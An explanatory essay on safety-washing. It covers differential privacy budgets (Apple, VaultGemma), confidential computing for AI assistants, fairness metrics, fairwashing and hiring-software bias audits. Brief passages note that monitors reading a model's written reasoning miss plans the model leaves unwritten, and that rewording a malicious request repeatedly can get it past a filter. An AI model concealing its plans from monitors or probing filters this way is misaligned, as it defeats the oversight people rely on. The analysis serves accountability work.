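By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced. Seven weeks earlier, it had said it aspired to safety arguments as rigorous as those for a nuclear plant. The cases may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether they meet that standard just from knowing that they exist. Four outside assessors have agreed to do work that complements the cases, though thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports limits on what one of them may publish.

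### The Safety Washing Index

Reading and judging a safety case takes time and expertise. The Safety Washing Index, an audit rubric in *Safety Washing*, combines five mechanisms behind overestimated test results, and its design must meet four formal requirements.

The paper also distinguishes "structural decoupling" from ordinary distribution shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in testing. The term suggests a deeper disconnect between a model's score and its behaviour, which more realistic test questions might not fix. According to the paper, published results already provide evidence for all five mechanisms. That evidence would show that the problem is real, but auditors would also need to know whether models that do well on the index cause less harm in use.

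Any rubric of this kind could mislead if good marks on one criterion made up for failure on another. For example, a company might be completely open about a measure that has no effect on the harm it is meant to reduce.

### Partial measures and inflated claims

Defenders can object that strict tests would rule out useful work. Hardly any measure would pass all seven criteria, and the hypothetical filter prevents 180 frauds even though it leaves most routes open. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They expect developers to combine several moderate arguments, and OpenAI similarly describes its safeguards as layers that back each other up.

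Layering safety measures only helps if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning will both miss a plan that the model doesn't write down. Using both therefore doesn't double the protection, though either one may still be worth having.

A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* distinguished developers who reduce sexist answers to learn how to control a model, developers who do so because they care about sexism, and people who find AI safety very hard and turn to things they already know how to do. All of them might build the same filter and prevent the same sexist answers, but only a developer who claimed that the filter reduced the risk of extinction should have to give the public evidence for that claim.

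The amount of evidence a company needs therefore depends on what it claims. If it says that its filter blocks 90% of invoice fraud, and that invoice fraud is about a fifth of all fraud, critics should check those figures and, if they are accurate, have no reason to call the claim safety-washing. If it says that its chatbot is now safe, it needs something close to a safety case. Critics also shouldn't treat a company that publishes a modest figure more harshly than one that publishes nothing, because that would discourage companies from publishing.

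Accurate wording can't solve every problem. If the company widened the release because of the filter, there would still be 230 more frauds a year even if it described the filter perfectly, and the fault would lie in the decision to release.

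## Privacy-enhancing technologies: what they guarantee and what they leave open

A company can come closest to proving a safety claim with privacy-enhancing technologies. Differential privacy, the best known of these, mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one person from a computation's output. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas testers who attack a chatbot can only try the attacks they think of. But a company can set the limit so loosely that it protects almost nothing, or apply the technique to something other than what its customers worry about. Critics call it privacy-washing when a company advertises a privacy technique whose guarantee is weak or irrelevant.

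Researchers turned to such limits because removing names from data had failed to protect privacy. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, recalls that Latanya Sweeney could single out 87.1% of the people in the 1990 US census from their ZIP code, birth date and sex. When the governor of Massachusetts said that a release of anonymous health records didn't endanger privacy, Sweeney found his records in it and mailed them to him. Other researchers matched some of the film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the Internet Movie Database. This revealed those people's viewing histories, which can hint at their politics or sexual orientation.

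### A limit on what one person's data can change

Suppose an algorithm A takes in a dataset and publishes a result. Let D and D′ be two versions of the dataset that differ only in one person's data. The algorithm is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from δ, a very small allowance for exceptions. ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If ε and δ are both 0, the result can't depend on anyone's data, so it is perfectly private but has no use.

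Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, illustrates what ε means. Say a researcher asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A tax evader then says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

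Suppose you thought there was a 1% chance that a woman had evaded tax, and she answers "yes". Out of 10,000 people like her, 100 are evaders, of whom 75 say "yes", and 9,900 are honest, of whom 2,475 say "yes". So 75 of the 2,550 people who say "yes" are evaders, which means your estimate should rise to 2.9%, and she can plausibly say that the coin made her answer "yes". The researcher can still estimate how common evasion is, because if 30% of the population evade tax, about 40% will say "yes", and the first figure can be calculated from the second.

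Because ε is an exponent, the guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. With ε = 16, the odds can rise by a factor of up to about 8.9 million, so a one-in-a-million suspicion could rise to about 90%. Such a guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the algorithm may leak much less in practice.

Budgets also add up, so if the researcher asks the same woman five times and she flips new coins each time, the total budget is 5 × ln 3, or about 5.5. Five "yes" answers multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the 1% suspicion to 71%. A company that gives the ε for a single answer tells its customers little unless it also says how many answers it collects.

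One strength of differential privacy is that anyone can add up the privacy losses from separate releases to bound the total. Cyffers contrasts it with k-anonymity, an older method that makes each record look like at least k − 1 others. Two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together identify someone, and the method does not show when this can happen. With differential privacy, an attacker also cannot weaken the guarantee by further processing the published result without new access to the original data.

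Differential privacy limits only the extra harm that comes from taking part in a study. Even a strict privacy budget doesn't hide facts about whole populations. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part.

### Apple's daily budget

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect some data about how people use their devices while keeping those data private even from Apple. It didn't say what ε it used. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by decompiling the Mac software, changing its settings and watching what it prepared to send (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

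They found that when someone typed an emoji, the Mac added noise to the record and stored it in a database. Every 18 hours, a program picked some of the stored records for a report to Apple. Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, which is ordinary in academic work, but the software allowed more than one record a day for two of the four uses that Apple had announced, and the daily budgets for all four added up to 16:

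| Type of data | ε per record | Records allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to pages inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Not every device could reach this total. The Mac didn't yet collect links to pages inside apps, so its maximum was 6 a day, while iPhones running iOS 10.1.1 could reach 14. But Tang and colleagues found no limit on the total over a device's lifetime, because the allowance renewed daily and unused amounts carried over. Wired reported in 2017 that Google claimed a lifetime maximum of 8 or 9 for a similar system in Chrome.

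Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what a privacy budget of 14 a day could mean. If someone's phone reported daily, with that budget, whether she has a one-in-a-million medical condition, an analyst could be about 50% sure that she has it after one report and almost certain after two. The arithmetic is right, since e^14 is about 1.2 million, but the example assumes that the whole budget is used on a single fact, whereas Apple spread it over emoji, words and links.

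Apple made a similar objection, telling Wired that the researchers had added together privacy budgets for unrelated types of data and so wrongly assumed that someone could combine a person's emoji data with her health records. It also said it didn't build profiles of individuals over time, discarded identifiers such as IP addresses, and collected the data only from people who had opted in. Korolova replied that differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the company does with the data, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without telling anyone.

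Korolova has the better argument about the guarantee. Apple had promised privacy "even from Apple", and customers don't have that if they must trust Apple to delete identifiers. But Apple has a fair point about actual harm. If it did delete them, an analyst at the company would have found it very hard to collect one person's reports over many days. Tang and colleagues also praised the deployment and found real precautions in it. For instance, if someone raised a record's ε above 2, the software reset it to 1 and effectively kept the record out of the reports.

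Tang and colleagues had complained mainly about secrecy. Apple then became more open about its privacy budgets but did not make them smaller. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published later in 2017, explains the method and gives an ε of 4 for emoji, four times what Tang and colleagues had found on the Mac. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* lists the budget and daily limit for each feature. Typing suggestions have an ε of 4 and a limit of two contributions a day, and the kinds of health data people edit have an ε of 2 and a limit of one contribution a day.

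Apple states its guarantee for a single event, such as typing one emoji. The phone turns the emoji into a row of 1,024 bits, all 0 except for one 1, whose position depends on the emoji and a randomly chosen formula. It then flips each bit with a fixed probability and sends the row. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives this probability as 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is about 12% when ε is 4, so the row sent contains about 120 false 1s, plus the real one if it wasn't flipped.

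Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives a different formula, 1/(1 + e^ε), which works out at 1.8%, or about 18 false ones. If phones scrambled the row that way, the true ε would be 8. The overview may just be carelessly written, but a customer can't tell from the two documents which formula her phone uses. One version of the overview also says Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months, while another says three.

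Apple has since extended the technique to its AI features. According to MacStories, it checks whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on the devices of people who share analytics, and the devices sometimes send a random answer. Apple says it sets the noise so that a term becomes discoverable only if hundreds of people use it. Customers can understand that threshold more easily than a value of ε, but the threshold keeps rare phrases out of Apple's results, whereas ε limits what someone could learn from one device's answer.

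### VaultGemma and the cost of a strict budget

Language models can memorise passages from their training text, including people's personal details, and repeat them. Google's *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to prevent this from the start by using differential privacy throughout training. The model has a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was the largest openly released model trained this way at the time.

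In ordinary language-model training, a program repeatedly takes a batch of text passages, calculates how each one would change the model, and applies the average change. Private training also shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no single passage can move the model far, and then adds random noise to the total, which hides most of the effect one passage still has. VaultGemma went through 100,000 such updates. Each used about 518,000 passages, because the same noise does less damage when spread over more passages.

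The result is a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for all of training, with a δ of about one in nine billion. At that budget, someone who was 1% sure that a certain passage was in the training data could become about 7% sure. Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly, by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its next 50 with the original. All the earlier Gemma models reproduced some passages exactly or nearly exactly, but the researchers detected no such passages from VaultGemma.

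But the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text, rather than each person. If someone's address appears in eight sequences, the limit for all eight together is ε = 16, and δ grows as well. This could easily happen, since the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. People whose details have spread across the web, such as victims of online harassment, therefore get the weakest formal protection. The memorisation test offers them some reassurance, but it checked for copied text, and a model can reveal an address without copying the sentence it came from.

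VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models did about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%. Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 39.8%, and a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below GPT-2's 47.9%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used an older training recipe.

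Weak models also make things up, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training makes this worse in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that had appeared after its original training data ended, had it write articles on the same subjects, and used another model to check each claim against the real article. For articles about AI, the real article supported 37.7% of the claims after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. Without any of the new training, it supported 32.9%. For science articles the loss from private training was smaller, from 56.1% to about 53.5% at either ε.

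These differences are modest, and the one between ordinary training and ε = 16 on the AI articles could be due to chance. Human raters found a larger gap among the articles that had scored well with the automatic checker. They judged that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training makes a model's next-word predictions less certain, which leaves more room for wrong words. VaultGemma also trailed the ordinary Gemma models on factual accuracy.

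Ramesh and colleagues expected a privacy-protected model to lose rare facts, which are the ones most likely to be private. The models replaced those facts with false ones instead of leaving them out. If a hospital used such a model to draft discharge summaries, the model would be less likely to reveal one patient's history to another but more likely to get a patient's own history wrong. Which risk is greater depends on the hospital and on whether a doctor checks the summaries.

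None of this makes VaultGemma an example of privacy-washing, because Sinha and colleagues state the privacy budget, define what it covers, point out the problem with repeated documents and report the loss in performance. Their hope that the work will help others build "safe, responsible, and private AI" goes beyond the guarantee, which has no bearing on whether a model gives dangerous advice. A company that advertised all its models as private because of VaultGemma would be making a false claim, since the ordinary Gemma models repeated training text.

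### How to make a budget look small

Cyffers worries about privacy-washing, but she is equally worried that people will use it as a reason to reject differential privacy. She thinks researchers have treated a small ε as a goal in itself, which rewards those who leave things out of the calculation.

Her main example is pretraining on "public" data. A developer trains a model on the open web without protection, applies differential privacy only when adding private data at the end, and reports a small ε for that last stage. If the private data, or close copies of them, were also on the web, the model may already have memorised them, which the reported ε doesn't cover. Researchers do something similar when they pretrain a model on one image collection and then treat an overlapping collection as private. Sinha and colleagues raise the same objection and warn that a model with only this partial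 protection can create "a false sense of security".

A developer can also change who the budget protects against. Suppose 10,000 phones help to train a model, and each sends the company's server an update with an ε of 100. By an approximate rule from Cyffers, the budget for someone who sees only the finished model is 100 divided by the square root of 10,000, which is 1. Both numbers are correct for the same training process, but 1 is the relevant one only for people who trust the server.

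A developer can also protect only part of each record. "Label differential privacy" applies the budget only to the outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement, and treats everything else about the person as public. Cyffers calls small budgets of this kind deeply misleading, because if a model can predict the clicks accurately from the rest of the data, that data reveals what the budget is supposed to protect. She thinks no technique can fix this when the private fact is what the company wants to predict, and that using differential privacy there amounts to privacy-washing.

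She also says Apple advertised a budget of 1. This seems to be a mistake, because Tang and colleagues found that Apple had published no figure, so they had to extract the per-record values from its software. Her broader point still holds, since users could learn little about the total from a small budget for one record.

### Whether a large budget is always bad

Many experts would dismiss any large privacy budget (ε). Francis wrote in *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theoreticians generally consider an ε below 0.1 very safe and one below 1.0 probably fine. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), thirteen privacy experts rated statements about synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, and agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of how exposed people are unless it is close to 0.

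Cyffers disagrees, because the protection a given ε provides depends on how many answers are possible. In the tax survey, people gave their true answer 75% of the time with an ε of about 1.1. If a survey asked people to name their favourite emoji out of 3,790, and had them sometimes name another at random, the same ε would mean false answers 99.92% of the time, and the survey would be almost useless. Getting back to 75% true answers would take an ε of about 9.3. Each person's emoji answer would still have a one-in-four chance of being false, but in the tax survey the same ε would have people answer truthfully 99.99% of the time, which gives them almost no protection.

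This is a good reason not to judge ε without knowing the task, but a survey with many possible answers can still reveal a lot about a person. Before the emoji survey, a stranger guessing your favourite at random had a 1 in 3,790 chance of being right, and afterwards he has a 75% chance. In the tax survey, a stranger with no idea either way would go from 50% to 75%. He ends up equally sure in both cases, but he learns far more about your emoji. McSherry's patient had the same problem, since the probability that she had her rare condition rose from one in a million to one in two. Having many possible answers protects people who are content for an observer to remain somewhat unsure, but it does less for people whose answer would be very surprising.

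Cyffers' stronger argument is that the alternatives to differential privacy are worse. Some companies prefer to measure how closely synthetic records resemble the originals, because this is easier to explain than ε. She says this doesn't protect anyone, and Pilgram and colleagues also advise against using such scores on their own to report privacy. Another method, InstaHide, was still promoted as private after researchers had shown that they could reconstruct the hidden data. Cyffers wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who offers privacy without differential privacy has to justify it.

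Companies resist strict privacy budgets because they lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, she reports that the best ordinary models score around 90%, while a fully private one with ε = 8 scored 39.2%. If customers regard every budget above 1 as a fraud, a company may see no reason to use differential privacy at all. But a company with a large budget can still make the true and useful claim that it added noise and found no leaks in its own tests, without calling its product "provably private".

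The expert panel recommended testing differentially private data with the same simulated attacks as any other data. Cyffers also values such attacks because they show what a privacy budget means in practice. Since the tests show what today's attackers can do and the budget limits what future ones could do, outsiders should ask for the missing one when a company publishes only one of them.

### Private techniques in intrusive services

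A company could also get the mathematics right and still use people's data in a way they would hate. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, this would violate their privacy, because privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow fits depends on who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is passed on. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist. Telling her employer the same thing would violate her privacy because the employer is the wrong recipient.

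*When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) applies this theory to privacy-enhancing technologies. In its hypothetical example, a developer trains a language model on a hospital's patient records using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them, so the developer never sees a record. The hospital could use the model to simulate conversations with patients for staff training, which serves the purpose for which patients gave their information. If the hospital sells the model to an advertiser that wants to know when to target people with drug ads, it breaks with that purpose, even though the encryption worked perfectly.

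Differential privacy wouldn't solve this either. It could stop the finished model from revealing any one patient's record, but the advertiser wants to know how people behave before they start looking for treatment, and differential privacy preserves general patterns like that.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider's real-world example is Google's plan to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise the same browser on many websites. Google proposed to keep browsing histories hidden from other companies, and largely from itself, while still showing people advertisements based on their behaviour. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider accepted that this would be more private than cookies but doubted that it was private overall, because people would still see highly personalised and perhaps manipulative advertisements everywhere they went.

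In 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, and in October 2025 it retired most of the replacement technologies. That left people with the old system, which even these critics considered worse. This doesn't refute their criticism, since the replacements were also a form of tracking. But it shows that the alternative to a partial improvement may be the old practice rather than the critics' ideal.

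A privacy-enhancing technology can also make an intrusive practice more common. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider discuss anonymous credentials, which let someone prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. For a pornography site that must check ages, this is much better than storing copies of passports. But once such checks cost little and seem harmless, other sites may start to demand proof of age, address or identity that they never needed before. People may then have to go through many more checks, even though each one reveals less.

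Contextual integrity can't prove a violation the way a calculation can prove a privacy budget. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider acknowledge that the theory favours established customs, some of which may be bad, so they call an information flow that breaks with custom only a prima facie violation. One must then ask whom the new flow helps or harms and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. A hospital and its patients might disagree in good faith about the answers. A company can still answer these questions in public, but saying that it encrypts everything doesn't answer any of them.

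### Private servers for AI assistants

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most large AI models, so when a phone sends a question to one, the server normally has to decrypt it, and the company running the server could then read it. Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce this risk. The server's processor isolates the memory the model runs in so that the company's administrators can't read it.

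The user also needs evidence that the server works this way, which engineers provide through a process called attestation. When the server starts up, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. It sends the question only if both checks pass, encrypted so that only that server can open it.

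Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute. Apple publishes the software its servers run so that researchers can look for flaws. If an Apple engineer secretly added a program to copy people's questions, the software's fingerprint would change. Phones would then refuse to connect unless Apple also put the altered version on the public list, where researchers might find it.

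This is a much stronger protection than a promise in a privacy policy, but users still have to trust Apple, which designs the processors, writes the software and runs the data centres. Outsiders can check that a signature is valid, but they can't open the chip that made it, and they may overlook a flaw in the published software. Anyone who extracted the secret key from the chip could make a rigged server look genuine. Unlike differential privacy, confidential computing depends on the engineers having made no serious mistakes.

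A private server also protects data only while they are on it. Apple tells customers that with its AI features "no one else can access your personal data". *The future of Siri*, a post on a cryptography blog, explains why this promise will become harder to keep. An assistant can summarise your messages on a sealed server, but to arrange a dinner it has to search the web, perhaps consult another company's model, send invitations and write to your friends. Each step passes some of your information to someone else, and the server can't control what they do with it. CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling* describes a related worry about where people's data go when they give the system a command.

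So the guarantee is strongest for the least capable assistants. If a company keeps the same advertising as its assistant gains new abilities, its claims may become exaggerated.

### Hiding conversations from the people who look for misuse

Privacy can also conflict with other safety work. AI companies look for fraudsters, hackers and people seeking weapons by monitoring how customers use their models. If a company can't read conversations, it can't do this in the usual way.

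The company can still put a filter on the private server to block dangerous requests, but blocking is only part of monitoring. Suppose someone rewords a request for malicious software 500 times, and the filter stops the first 499. On an ordinary service, the company would probably notice and suspend the account long before the 500th attempt. On a server that keeps no record of conversations and sends the company no reports, nothing would link each attempt to the earlier ones. The company would also struggle to learn from the successful attempt, because it would never see it.

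One compromise is for the filter to alert the company when it finds something serious. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider examine a similar idea, client-side scanning, in which a phone checks messages for illegal material before encrypting them. Supporters say the encryption stays intact and innocent people's messages never leave their phones. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider answer that the police would still learn something about everyone, since no alert means the scan found nothing. In liberal societies the police normally need a warrant to intercept someone's messages, but the scan applies to every phone without one. Other experts they cite warn that a government could later expand the list of material the scan searches for.

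The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect, because a person who asks a company's model for help is already dealing with the company, whereas a private message is meant for a friend. A company can also close an account without telling the police anything. But errors would be a problem in both cases. If an assistant handled 100 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the company would receive 10,000 innocent conversations every day, many probably about sensitive subjects such as drugs or abuse.

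How much monitoring to give up should depend on what the model can do. A small model that summarises messages would be of little use to a criminal, and reading people's messages to catch misuse would do more harm than good. If a model can break into computer networks, keeping conversations private would protect attackers as well as honest customers. A company that offers such a model on private servers can truthfully advertise that it can't read what its customers write, but it should also say how it would detect a customer using the model for an attack.

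## Fairness constraints and bias audits

Researchers mostly agree on what differential privacy means, though they argue about how large a privacy budget may be. Fairness has many definitions, and a model can meet one while failing another. If a company calls its hiring software "fair", job applicants learn little unless it says which statistic it equalised, for which groups, and who checked the result.

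Demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of each group. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects someone and G is the person's group, this is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)

Equalised odds compares only people who are alike in the quality the model tries to predict. If Y = 1 means that someone is qualified, the model must satisfy two equations:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1)

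P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = 1)

In other words, a qualified person has the same chance of selection in either group, and so does an unqualified one.

American employers pay most attention to the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. US agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing 40% by 50% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8, so the employer just passes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

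The rule is a looser form of demographic parity, and it can be too loose. An employer that advances 99% of men and 90% of women passes easily, with a ratio of 0.91, yet it rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

### How a constraint enters a model

In ordinary training, a program searches for the model that makes the fewest errors. A developer can add a fairness constraint by telling the program to consider only models whose selection rates differ by no more than some limit *t*:

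minimise errors, subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1)| ≤ *t*

Setting *t* to 0 requires exact parity, and a larger *t* lets the model fit the data more closely. Free software such as Fairlearn can train many kinds of models this way, using this statistic or others.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and set a different cut-off score for each group. A lender could approve applicants above 600 points in one group and above 570 in the other. This is simple, but the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex.

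Developers can also train a model without data on race or sex, test it for bias on people whose race and sex they know, and discard it if it fails. Leaving race out isn't enough, because other information can stand in for it. Illinois has prohibited employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

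### A perfect predictor that fails the four-fifths rule

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for jobs. In group A, 500 are qualified, and in group B, 300 are. A perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified applicants. Its selection rates are 50% and 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6, so the predictor fails the four-fifths rule. But it satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no mistakes in either group.

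Now suppose the developer forces both selection rates to 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Selected by the perfect predictor | 500 | 300 |
| Selected under equal rates | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified people rejected under equal rates | 100 | 0 |
| Unqualified people selected under equal rates | 0 | 100 |

The impact ratio is now 1, but the model no longer satisfies equalised odds. It rejects 20% of the qualified people in group A and none in group B, and it accepts about 14% of the unqualified people in group B and none in group A. If the developer wants a ratio of only 0.8, it can fill the 800 jobs with 444 people from A and 356 from B, making 56 mistakes in each group instead of 100.

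A better algorithm can't remove this conflict. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *a* the chance that the model selects a qualified person and *b* the chance that it selects an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is then *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*). Under equalised odds, *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, so their selection rates differ by

(*a* − *b*) × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

This is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or if *a* equals *b*, in which case the model can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones. Otherwise, a developer has to give up demographic parity or equalised odds.

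The choice depends partly on where the label "qualified" came from. If it came from managers who underrated people in group B, some of the 100 "unqualified" people whom the constraint brings in may be able to do the job. The perfect predictor would have reproduced the managers' prejudice and still had equal error rates. This is the best argument for comparing selection rates. If the label is accurate, equal selection rates deny 100 qualified people a job, though an employer could still accept this to make up for unequal schooling.

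A company can truthfully report whichever fairness test its model passes. The seller of the perfect predictor could advertise equal error rates, and its rival could advertise equal selection rates. Neither claim is safety-washing if the company names the test. Either company would mislead buyers by calling its model "free from bias", because buyers would assume the model had also passed the test it failed.

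### Explanations that look fairer than the model

A company that keeps its model secret might offer the public a simplified explanation of how the model decides, and that explanation can be misleading. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) uses its title word to mean promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. The paper shows that an explanation can closely match an unfair model's decisions while looking much fairer. In one experiment, the explanation agreed with about 91% of the model's decisions but appeared less than half as unfair.

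*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later found that such explanations also matched the model's decisions about new people. An auditor therefore can't rule out fairwashing just by checking how well an explanation matches the model. Both papers used public datasets, such as census records, and show what a dishonest company could do rather than what any company has done. But they give regulators a good reason to ask for the decisions themselves, or for the model.

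### The pymetrics audit

The recruitment company pymetrics gave outsiders its source code. Job applicants play twelve short games based on psychological studies, and the company's software recommends those who play like an employer's best current staff. The company trains each model on about 50 to 100 of those employees and a larger comparison group. It then tests the model on more than 10,000 past players who have stated their sex and race, and promises not to deploy any model with an impact ratio below 0.8.

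In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it "proactively" removes bias from each of its algorithms, and compared an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car. The audit the company commissioned in 2020 was narrower than this comparison suggests.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University audited a company's models. The team checked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described, whether the models used race or sex directly, whether a dishonest client or the company's staff could get a biased model past the tests, and whether the handling of missing data distorted the results.

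The company did well on most of these. The code applied the rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, and the models took neither sex nor race as an input. When the auditors fed in manipulated employee data, the software either produced a model that passed or stopped. Some groups had more missing data than others, but this made little difference to the results.

The weakest point in pymetrics' process was its reliance on employees to run the bias test. A data scientist could upload a model without running it, because the final system didn't repeat the test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review. The auditors thought this was reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

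Before the work began, they had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups it compared. They also did not examine:

- whether the games measure ability or predict performance at work;
- combinations of race and sex, such as Black women;
- versions of the software customised for particular clients;
- the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

Omitting combined groups, such as Black women, could hide severe discrimination. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a model selects 20 white men, 80 white women, 80 Black men and 20 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but a Black woman has a quarter of a Black man's chance of being selected. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in examining such combinations but saw a legal risk in choosing a less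 accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognise.

A more important omission is that the audit did not examine whether the games work. A model that picked people by lottery would usually pass the four-fifths rule. The company did require a minimum level of predictive accuracy, and the auditors kept to it in their tests, but accuracy here means distinguishing an employer's high performers from other players. If the games have little to do with the job, the software rejects people for a bad reason, even if it does so at similar rates in every group.

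The company also paid for the audit through a research grant to the university, and had to pay in full before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret and had the right to publish bad results, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

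These were good precautions, and unpaid auditing would leave the work to people who can afford to do it for nothing. The questions the auditors agreed not to ask are a bigger concern than the payment. Pymetrics could truthfully say that its code does what its documents describe. But a client who took the result to mean that the software was fair in every sense, or that it chose good employees, would be relying on something the auditors hadn't checked. Pymetrics had shown the auditors confidential results from studies of whether its games work, and the auditors urged the company to publish them.

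### New York City's audit law

New York City began requiring some employers to carry out bias audits in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test the software every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must cover sex, race and their combinations, so it includes the groups that the pymetrics audit left out. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

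But the software doesn't have to reach any particular ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers needn't do anything about a bad result. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits under other laws were meant to push them towards fairer software.

Few audit results became public. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

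This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others can decide that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human's conclusion. Employers using identical software could therefore have different duties. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply. Another said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, though it still used them elsewhere.

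Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a strong reason to keep them secret. A low ratio can help a rejected applicant sue, and damages could exceed a fine under Local Law 144. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search.

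Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an audit reports many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later sample was also much larger.

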